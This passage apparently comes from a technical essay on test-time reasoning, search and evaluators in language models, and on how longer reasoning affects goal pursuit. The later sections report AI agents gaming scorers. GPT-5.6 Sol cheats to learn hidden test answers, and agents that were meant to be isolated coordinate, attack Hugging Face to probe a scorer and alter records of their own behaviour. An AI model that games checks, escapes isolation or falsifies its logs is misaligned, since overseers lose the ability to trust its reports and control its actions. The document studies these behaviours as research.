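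The evaluator can be a *reward model*, a separate network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It can also be a program that checks whether every train connection works, or the model's own judgment of whether it is on track. The model uses its own judgment when it writes that a four-minute change is too tight and starts again with an earlier train.

The analogy between step-by-step reasoning and search is weakest for the world model. MuZero's policy suggests a move, and its world model then predicts the result. A language model writes both in one sentence, such as "The 7:04 train arrives in Basel at 8:00." The next state is always known, because it is the previous text plus the new sentence, but the sentence may be false. The model can write about a train that does not exist, with no check like a chess simulator's rejection of illegal moves, and every later step may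 rely on that train.

The k-step formula gets simpler because usually only the finished answer earns a reward. The value of a line of reasoning is then the evaluator's score for the text at the point where the reasoning stops. The depth k depends on what counts as a step, which has no agreed definition. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step at every blank line. A text of 8,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, has 8,000 steps if each token counts as a step, but perhaps 50 if steps are split at blank lines.

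### Four ways to use more computation

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N complete answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. With a perfect scorer and a model that is right 10% of the time, the chance of returning a correct answer is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 81% for 16 answers and 99.9% for 64. With an imperfect scorer, the chance can be much lower.

*Tree search* also scores unfinished reasoning. In beam search, a version described in *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the program might sample 16 first steps, keep the four with the best scores, and sample four continuations of each. It then repeats the process with the 16 resulting two-step beginnings until the answers are complete. A program can also search over lines of reasoning with Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does over moves.

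*Majority voting* samples N answers from the model and returns the most common one. It needs no evaluator, but its accuracy depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed. When N is large, the vote almost always returns the model's most likely answer. That answer is right if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, but wrong if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time.

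The fourth method is *one long chain of reasoning*, from a model that reinforcement learning has trained to check its work and backtrack. The best-known early account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published that January. To train a model called R1-Zero, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward for a correct result and for the right format. The training then compared each reward r with the others in its group:

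A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then A is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed R1-Zero how to check its work, but during training its answers grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

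Best-of-N and tree search are search in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense. As in AlphaEvolve, ordinary code outside the model compares the candidates, so neither method makes the language model itself a mesa-optimizer. Voting compares answers only to estimate which one the model is most likely to give, and has no objective for judging how good an answer is.

A long reasoning chain is sometimes a search. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) converts long chains into trees. In its examples from one DeepSeek model, a response to a mathematics problem backtracks repeatedly, a response to a programming problem starts many independent lines of reasoning but follows up few of them, and a response to a college-level multiple-choice question hardly branches. Each example is a single response, but they suggest that the same model may search on one task and reason straight through on another.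 Even where the text branches, it does not show whether the network represents an objective that it uses to compare the branches.

### More of the future, or more thought about the present

In the railway example, the extra text simulates events. One paragraph traces the journey on the 7:04 to Basel and onward until a connection fails, and the next traces the journey on the 6:04. Each moves forward in time through what would happen to the traveller, so the extra computation provides lookahead.

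The *DeepSeek-R1* paper contains an example of the other kind. A model in training had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a greater than 1. It squared both sides twice, reached an equation in x⁴, and then stopped to recheck its steps. The question already determined the answer, so the model had no future events to simulate, and the extra text helped it work out something about its present situation. In the k-step formula, this is a slower and more accurate V(s_0), with k still at 0.

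The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes the written steps of a model's reasoning as external memory, where the model can store an intermediate result, retrieve it later and carry it forward. According to the survey, this process continues even when the written reasoning is hidden or meaningless. Some of the benefit of a long chain therefore comes from the additional computation, whatever the text appears to describe.

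A chain of reasoning can also branch without predicting future events. Someone who tries one substitution in an equation, gives up and tries another is searching among possible arguments. The length of a chain is therefore weak evidence of lookahead depth or reach. On a set of 2024 contest problems, DeepSeek's R1 model wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and more than 18,000 on the hardest, though the answers did not depend on future events.

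A model's written reasoning may also lag behind its computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that a network's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while reading and writing, often carry a decisive part of the reasoning before it appears in the text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examines whether these states hold a plan for the whole chain or only support the next small step, and suggests that on simple tasks the early states may capture a rough gist.

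In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that reasons entirely in hidden states instead of text. They decoded which answer to a multiple-choice question it favoured at each internal step. The model first spread its probability over several answers, then settled on one, and in 32% of cases later abandoned it for another. Its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong answers with implausible ones, the early exploration became 54% shorter. The model was weighing options, much as in the first stage of a search, but the question supplied all the options and the model did not need to predict what would follow from any of them.

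### One long chain or many short ones

DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model without this training. On the 2024 contest problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8%. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 did and barely raised the score. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single chain of reasoning. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples cannot build on each other, so a model that cannot correct itself repeats the same mistakes.

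Voting also helps models that reason in long chains. On AIME 2024, voting among 64 answers raised R1's score to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of the 64 answers was right for 90.0% of the problems, or 27, so even a perfect evaluator choosing among them would have gained only one more problem.

R1 differed from GPT-4o in its training as well as in its longer reasoning, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) kept the models the same and varied only how they sampled. Models seemed to do better when they made several independent attempts than when they read their earlier attempts before each new one, although reading them should if anything help. The paper tested three explanations. Neither the way of combining the answers nor the longer text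 seemed to be the main cause, which leaves the explanation that a model explores less after seeing its earlier answers.

The better method may also depend on the task. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares models that backtrack within one chain with models that make independent attempts. Backtracking did better in Sudoku but worse in CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, partly because the backtracking model wrote out steps it could have done silently. It improved at CountDown when its training examples left out the last step of each search.

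### Scoring unfinished reasoning

Tree search needs an evaluator for partial answers, called a *process reward model* or step scorer. An *outcome reward model* scores only the whole answer. Step scorers come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Zeng and colleagues' scorer rates each step on whether it is correct and follows from the steps before it. Math-Shepherd, which *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses for comparison, was trained on labels estimating how often solutions continued from a given step reach the right answer.

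Only Math-Shepherd's kind of score is a value function like V in the k-step formula. A student who writes ten true but irrelevant equations gets full marks for correctness but is no closer to the answer. A student who makes a slip and is about to notice it gets a bad mark for correctness but may still be likely to reach the answer.

DeepSeek tried step scoring and tree search while developing R1 and reported that both were unsuccessful. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was right. Model-generated labels were unreliable, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The researchers also expected training against a learned scorer to cause *reward hacking*, where the model finds answers that score well without being good. Step scorers could still rank finished answers or guide a search, but in large-scale training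 the gain did not justify the extra computation.

The researchers based their tree search on AlphaZero's method. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, a search guided by a value model looked for answers, and the researchers trained both models on the results before the next round. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, so they limited how many the search could try from each point, and the search got stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train well enough to improve from round to round. The report adds that these failures do not mean the methods cannot work.

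Some later results are more favourable to tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it inside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The method expands the most promising node anywhere in the tree, and in experiments on a small model, this systematic exploration was essential to the gains. AlphaProof's tree search had two advantages that DeepSeek lacked, since Lean defines the steps of a proof and rejects invalid ones.

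### Scorers trained on mathematics

Most step scorers learned from mathematics problems, so testing them on other subjects is a good way to see how general an evaluator becomes. Zeng and colleagues had a small language model write 16 solutions per question for about 150 questions in each of 14 college subjects. They compared plain voting among the solutions with voting weighted by a scorer trained on mathematics.

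| Subject | Plain voting | Voting weighted by the mathematics scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% |
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 60.7% |
| Law | 35.9% | 36.3% |
| History | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 45.2% |
| Everything except mathematics | 56.6% | 57.3% |

The gain in mathematics is about seven questions and the gain in law about half a question, which is indistinguishable from chance. Step scorers transfer better to nearby subjects. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that they generalise from mathematics to programming. In *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025), a mathematics scorer guided a search on competition problems harder than those it had trained on, and accuracy was up to 30% higher than with voting at the same number of tokens.

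Zeng and colleagues then trained a scorer on 84,098 solutions from all 14 subjects, and in law it beat plain voting by 7.9%. A larger language model had labelled the steps, and the researchers' own check found that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. The labelling model needed the right answer and definitions of good and bad steps. Without either, its agreement with people on the solutions it had first labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%. This way of broadening an evaluator therefore works for any subject with known answers. It does not need a checker for every step, but it still leaves out most writing and advice.

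Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of scorer on 14 subjects. Each kind judged either steps or whole answers, and either wrote out a check first or gave its verdict directly. Among scorers that wrote no check, those that judged steps did better in mathematics, but not across the other subjects. In those subjects, the most reliable scorer wrote out a check and then judged the whole answer. *GenPRM* (2025) had proposed step scorers that reason before they judge, but this kind did worst in Lee and colleagues' wider comparison.

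One reason is that a step scorer has more chances to make a mistake when the answer is longer. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and rejects any answer in which it rejects a step. A correct five-step answer would pass 90% of the time, but a correct 50-step answer would pass only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the errors vary, that a step scorer's error grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, while a whole-answer scorer's error stays within a fixed limit.

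The other reason is that models can recover from mistakes, while step scorers usually learn to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong. In one set of mathematics solutions, 15.3% contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer, and step scorers did particularly badly on these. Models that reason like R1 routinely make and correct mistakes, so step scorers are poorly suited to them. But scoring whole answers with a written check took over a hundred times as long per solution as scoring without one.

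### Whether a model can tell that it is on track

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states carry information about whether its answers are right. Long chains of reasoning usually contain several intermediate answers. The researchers recorded the hidden state at each one and trained a *probe*, a very small network, to predict from that state whether the answer was right.

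The probe's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 50%. On the kind of problem it was trained on, the probe generally scored above 70%, and above 90% for one of the larger models on AIME problems. A probe on a similar model that had not been trained in long reasoning did much worse.

The information is present before the model writes its answer. For one model on mathematics problems, the probe was right 79% of the time once the answer was complete, and about 65% of the time when the model had written only a tenth of its reasoning. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also finds patterns in hidden states that distinguish successful from unsuccessful reasoning.

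This internal evaluator has limited generality. Probes trained on one set of school mathematics problems worked almost as well on another, but a probe trained on the easier set scored 56% on logic puzzles, barely above chance, compared with 67% for one trained on the puzzles. The failure may lie in the probe rather than the model, because the model might encode correctness differently in each field. Either way, using the signal would require training a new probe for each kind of task.

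The models also make poor use of the signal, often continuing to reason after they have reached the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the models as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold, they wrote 24% fewer tokens and were just as accurate.

### Selecting harder until quality falls

If the scorer is imperfect, taking the best of more answers eventually makes the result worse. This is the optimizer's curse again, with answers in place of plans. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and let a small reward model choose among them. Their repair used a second network, trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so the size of its error shows how far to distrust the score. The repaired score is

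repaired score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The table gives the share of questions the chosen answers got right.

| Questions | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
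| Mixed reasoning tasks | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the mixed tasks, heavy selection by reward-model score eliminated nearly all of the accuracy. The method in the last column, which ignores the reward model and picks the most typical answer, did best on two of the three sets. On those two sets, selecting by the reward model's scores did more harm than good at large N. The language model and reward model were both small, and a stronger reward model should allow more selection before accuracy falls.

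Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain why the curve has this shape. Rank all the answers a model might give by their reward-model score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The best of n answers has rank u with probability density n·u^(n−1), so its expected quality is

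f(n) = ∫ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true quality equals the rank except in the top 2%, where the answers exploit a flaw in the scorer and are worth nothing. Then f(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.98^(n+1). A single answer is worth 0.48 on average. The best of seven is worth 0.74, the best of 16 is worth 0.67, and the best of 64 is worth 0.26, because by then the sample usually includes an answer from the top 2%.

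Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and a wide class of similar methods, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, a developer who knows the true quality of a sample of answers can find the peak and stop there, since there is only one. A developer who has only the reward model cannot, because its scores keep rising past the peak.

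The same thing happens when selection occurs during training. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning using only rule-based rewards because learned reward models had proved vulnerable to hacking in large runs. It had no such rules for general helpfulness, so it used reward models there, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage.

### Reasoning learned on checkable tasks

A checker for mathematics or code can support very long training, so it matters whether the reasoning a model learns from it also helps on tasks that have no checker. R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, scored 75.8% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with fixed answers. DeepSeek's ordinary assistant V3, which starts from the same base model, scored 59.1%. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges replies to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6% and V3 scored 85.5%.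 R1, which was also trained with examples and reward models, scored 92.3%. R1-Zero had no training as an assistant, so it is unclear how much of its low Arena-Hard score comes from the kind of reward.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the possible causes by training copies of one small base model on 5,000 prompts each and changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. The reward model never saw a correct answer. The last two columns of the table show the share of comparisons that the model's replies won against a reference model's.

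| Training | Mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics prompts, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with a checker improved programming as much as any other training did, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved open-ended conversation. On Arena-Hard the gain was about 70% of the gain from chat training, and on AlpacaEval 2 it was about 45%. More checkable data did not close the gap with chat training. A model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects and with known answers, scored 30.3% on Arena-Hard and 65.0% on AlpacaEval 2.

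In the other direction, training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, falling slightly behind only on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness. Reasoning therefore seems to improve under any reasonably informative reward, but the model has to learn from the evaluator what makes a good reply to an open request. KataGo and the coin-seeking agent showed a similar split between skill and judgement.

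The conversation scores come from a language model judge. If the judge has the same biases as the reward model, some of the measured advantage of chat training reflects those biases. The gap stayed at 77.0% against 62.8% when the scoring discounted length and formatting, so neither explains it. The training runs lasted only 60 rounds, so they do not show whether the reward model would become misleading in a longer run.

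Other researchers are trying to make open-ended tasks checkable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns them into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) replaces the task with a game in which the program secretly makes one player a spy. Players earn a reward for identifying the spy, which the program can check exactly, and a reward for their own performance that grows as they attract fewer votes of suspicion. The program cannot check whether a player who escapes suspicion has written anything good.

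## What longer reasoning does to the pursuit of goals in language models

A language model that reasons for longer usually solves more problems, but it may not pursue goals any more consistently. To find out whether longer reasoning makes a model more coherent or only more capable, researchers need separate measures of how consistently it works towards a goal and how often it succeeds.

Any claim about how longer reasoning affects goal pursuit also has to specify which goal is meant. Suppose a language model books hotels. Its instructions set a *prompted goal*, such as finding a room under €100. Training may have given it a *learned goal* that the instructions never mention, such as finishing quickly or getting a high mark from whatever checks its work. It may also adopt a *goal formed during reasoning*, such as finding a discount code, which starts as a way to get a cheap room but may become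 the model's main aim for the rest of the run. Most measurements so far concern prompted goals.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

A model that pursues a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while a model that pursues nothing in particular should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

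error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

One way to split error into bias and variance is to write each answer as a list, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and measure error as the sum of squared differences from the right answer's list. As an invented example, suppose A is the right answer out of four. A model that always answers B has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that answers A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time has a bias² of 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 and a variance of 0.72, so its error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6.

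Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included the GPQA science questions, questions about a model's own attitudes to things such as being shut down, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes a bug in real software and automatic tests check the fix. Error-incoherence was higher on all of these tasks when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

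### Whether length causes the scatter

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. To rule this out, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate but much more incoherent. Even so, the extra length may not cause the incoherence, because a model that goes off track early will probably both write more and reach a less predictable answer.

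Varying the *reasoning budget*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, came closer to an experiment. Raising it improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Deliberately adding reasoning therefore makes models more capable and perhaps a little more consistent. The change in error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between a model's naturally short and naturally long answers.

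Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget leaves more room for backtracking and correcting errors. They looked for signs of this in the Qwen3 models by measuring how often "Wait" appeared relative to the length of the reasoning. This rate had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and the two rose together on a test of general knowledge.

Averaging separate attempts worked better. o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and its answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the invented model above, averaging eight answers would cut variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.16. An agent acting in the world can seldom do this because it usually cannot undo its actions and start again.

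Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The networks then took 2,048 steps on their own. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks learned the goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

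The imitated program always moved toward the correct target, so this experiment can't show what happens when training rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended, and they think their tasks contained little of the second kind. They worry that the second kind would dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly.

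### Doing less than a model can

A model can also fall short of a goal by not trying as hard as it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. They score it as

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

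A score of 1 means that the model uses all of its ability, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A weak model can score 1 because the score is relative to its own ability.

In one task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can learn their heights only by measuring, with an error of about 10% each time. It may measure as often as it likes. Everitt and colleagues first had each model measure a single block to find out how accurate it could be, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as accurately in the larger task. With five blocks, the average tower is 15 cm for a random pair and 17.5 cm for the best pair. A model's score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain its measuring skill should allow. If it should average 17 cm but averages 16 cm, it scores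 (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and moved on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when encouraged to "really go for it", but still fell far short of its full ability. The models kept roughly the same order across four different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

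These tests, from March and April 2025, do not settle what long reasoning does. Models could write out their thoughts before each action, but the dedicated reasoning models often made up the environment's replies, so Everitt and colleagues could not evaluate them systematically. A low score may also mean that a model was steadily pursuing a different goal. For example, training may have taught it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with the careful measuring that the tower task requires.

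### Drifting away from an assigned goal

To pursue a goal over a long task, a model must keep to it as well as work hard at it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured *goal drift*, the tendency to depart from an assigned goal over time. In their test, a language model manages an imaginary fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. News stories and emails then push it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to change. If a model puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score is 0.2.

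Four models ran 20 times in each setting. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when models were simply told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were simply told to minimise emissions. Telling models that this was their only goal reduced drift sharply. In a harder version, models were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its assigned goal over more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Models failed more often by keeping the old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

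Context length alone caused little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most drift scores fell well below their original level. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of random replies. They infer that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

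None of these four models had been trained to reason at length. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, testing two of them both with and without extended reasoning. Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more steps. Several kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, both reasoning models, consistently returned to the assigned goal.

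The paired versions show what reasoning added.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a run that had drifted under pressure | Less drift with reasoning, but incomplete recovery | Less drift with reasoning, but incomplete recovery |
| Continue a run that had failed to switch back after 16 steps | Reasoning did not clearly help | Full recovery only with reasoning |
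| Operator reverses the goal halfway | Switched reliably only with reasoning | Switched with or without reasoning |
| User contradicts the operator's goal | Reasoning helped it keep the operator's goal | Reasoning did not help |
| Rank hospital patients under pressure | Drifted only with reasoning | Drifted only without reasoning |

Reasoning usually helped, but not in every test or for both models. In the hospital test, the instructions were to rank insured patients first, while messages urged the model to rank patients by medical need. Extra reasoning may have made Sonnet 4.5's learned values more likely to override the instruction, but the experiment didn't test this, and each result came from only five runs.

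Even with reasoning, models often identified the right goal and then failed to follow it. In the trading task, they spent new money on the right shares but kept the ones they already held. Gemini 1.5 Pro likewise wrote that it should measure more and then did not. Reasoning seems to help a model work out what its goal requires more reliably than it helps the model act accordingly.

### Agents that pursued the score

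The models in these experiments strayed from the goal in their prompt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found behaviour that looks more like steady pursuit of a different goal.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains the time horizon as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. Sometimes GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to find out what the hidden tests or expected answers were.

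| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, but the gap between them is informative. An aimless model would score about the same under all three rules, since aimless behaviour rarely produces a passing result. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating often did. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does what the task's author wanted, while counting it as success measures how well it gets a pass. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

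A larger case followed in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with these tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

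The agents shared the aim of making the automatic scorer pass tasks they had not solved. METR judged that their attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent several days trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not built.

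Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. Others worked on ways to change the records of their own behaviour, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents also joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assignment.

This is strong evidence by the standards for coherence set out earlier, because the agents took many different actions that served one outcome and looked for a new route whenever they expected the old one to fail. But METR identified that outcome after the event, whereas a proper test names it in advance. The agents it studied had all used the message board, so they were a self-selected minority of those launched. METR also had to delegate much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

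### Why models look scattered in one study and single-minded in another

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as an error. On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues measured each repair against a perfect set of passed tests. A model that cheated past every test would have had no error, so it would have added nothing to bias or variance. METR's most striking evidence consists of such false successes. Researchers could therefore find that a model's failures are scattered and miss that its successes serve a goal nobody intended.

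How coherent agents look also depends on what an observer compares. The agents in July did many different things, so they look coherent only if the observer compares the purposes of their actions rather than the actions themselves.

The kind of task may also matter. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long run unless something corrects it. A model answering a science question gets no sign that it has gone wrong, but an agent writing code can run it, see it fail and try again. The July agents could also build on each other's findings and drop approaches that failed, and one agent assigned work to many of the others. However, agents on SWE-bench could run code too, and their error-incoherence still rose with the number of actions, so feedback alone is not enough to keep a model on course. The SWE-bench results come from 2025 models, and none of these studies varied the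 amount of feedback while keeping the model the same.

Training on scores could explain why the goal was to pass the check. When a program checks a model's work during training, passing the check and solving the problem usually earn the same reward, so training can instil either goal, as in the CoinRun experiment. On an impossible task, a model that aims to solve the problem should report that it cannot, while a model that aims to pass has reason to cheat. On this account, longer reasoning gives a model more ways to reach a wrong goal it already has, rather than creating that goal.

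No one has shown that this happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. The agents were instructed to obtain a secret piece of data as proof of a successful break-in, so some of the cheating may instead have happened because they pursued that goal too literally and disregarded the limits that came with it.

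The origin of the wish to understand the scorer is easier to trace. The wish depended on a mistaken expectation about this particular test, so it probably didn't come directly from the instructions or training. Agents formed it while reasoning, and many others then adopted it from the message board. Menon and colleagues found something similar on a small scale when models continued the drift in another model's record. A goal that arises in one agent's reasoning could therefore outlast that agent, as long as others read what it wrote.

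Behaviour alone may not show where a goal came from. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes that look for information about the goal in an agent's internal activations before and after it reasons. In the behavioural tests, the agent coped well with changes that didn't affect a task's difficulty, but it was influenced by irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

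METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

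## Which risk arguments survive when search is limited

Several well-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous are about an agent that compares every plan open to it and carries out the best one. Hybrid agents do not do this, so an argument that depends on full search may not apply to them, however capable they are.

There are four main risk arguments. Power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek it. Training may produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. A model may behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. And an agent that optimizes a flawed objective may push it to extremes nobody wanted.

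| Argument | Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Power is useful | Resources and open options help with most goals | Nothing from the agent, since this is about the world |
| | The agent's choices follow whatever goal it has | Search, a broad evaluator, or retraining for each goal |
| | The agent can reach outcomes that take power | Competence, however the agent came by it |
| | It cares too little about people to hold back | An evaluator that leaves people out or underweights them |
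| A goal of its own | Training produces a model that searches internally | Some search |
| | The search uses an objective represented inside the model | Some search |
| | That objective differs from the intended one | No search |
| | The model still pursues it skilfully in new situations | Search, a broad evaluator, or lucky habits |
| Good behaviour as a tactic | The model has an aim that outlasts training | No search |
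| | It knows that training would change it if it misbehaved | Knowledge of its own situation |
| | It concludes that behaving well now serves the aim later | Long reach, from search or from a broad evaluator |
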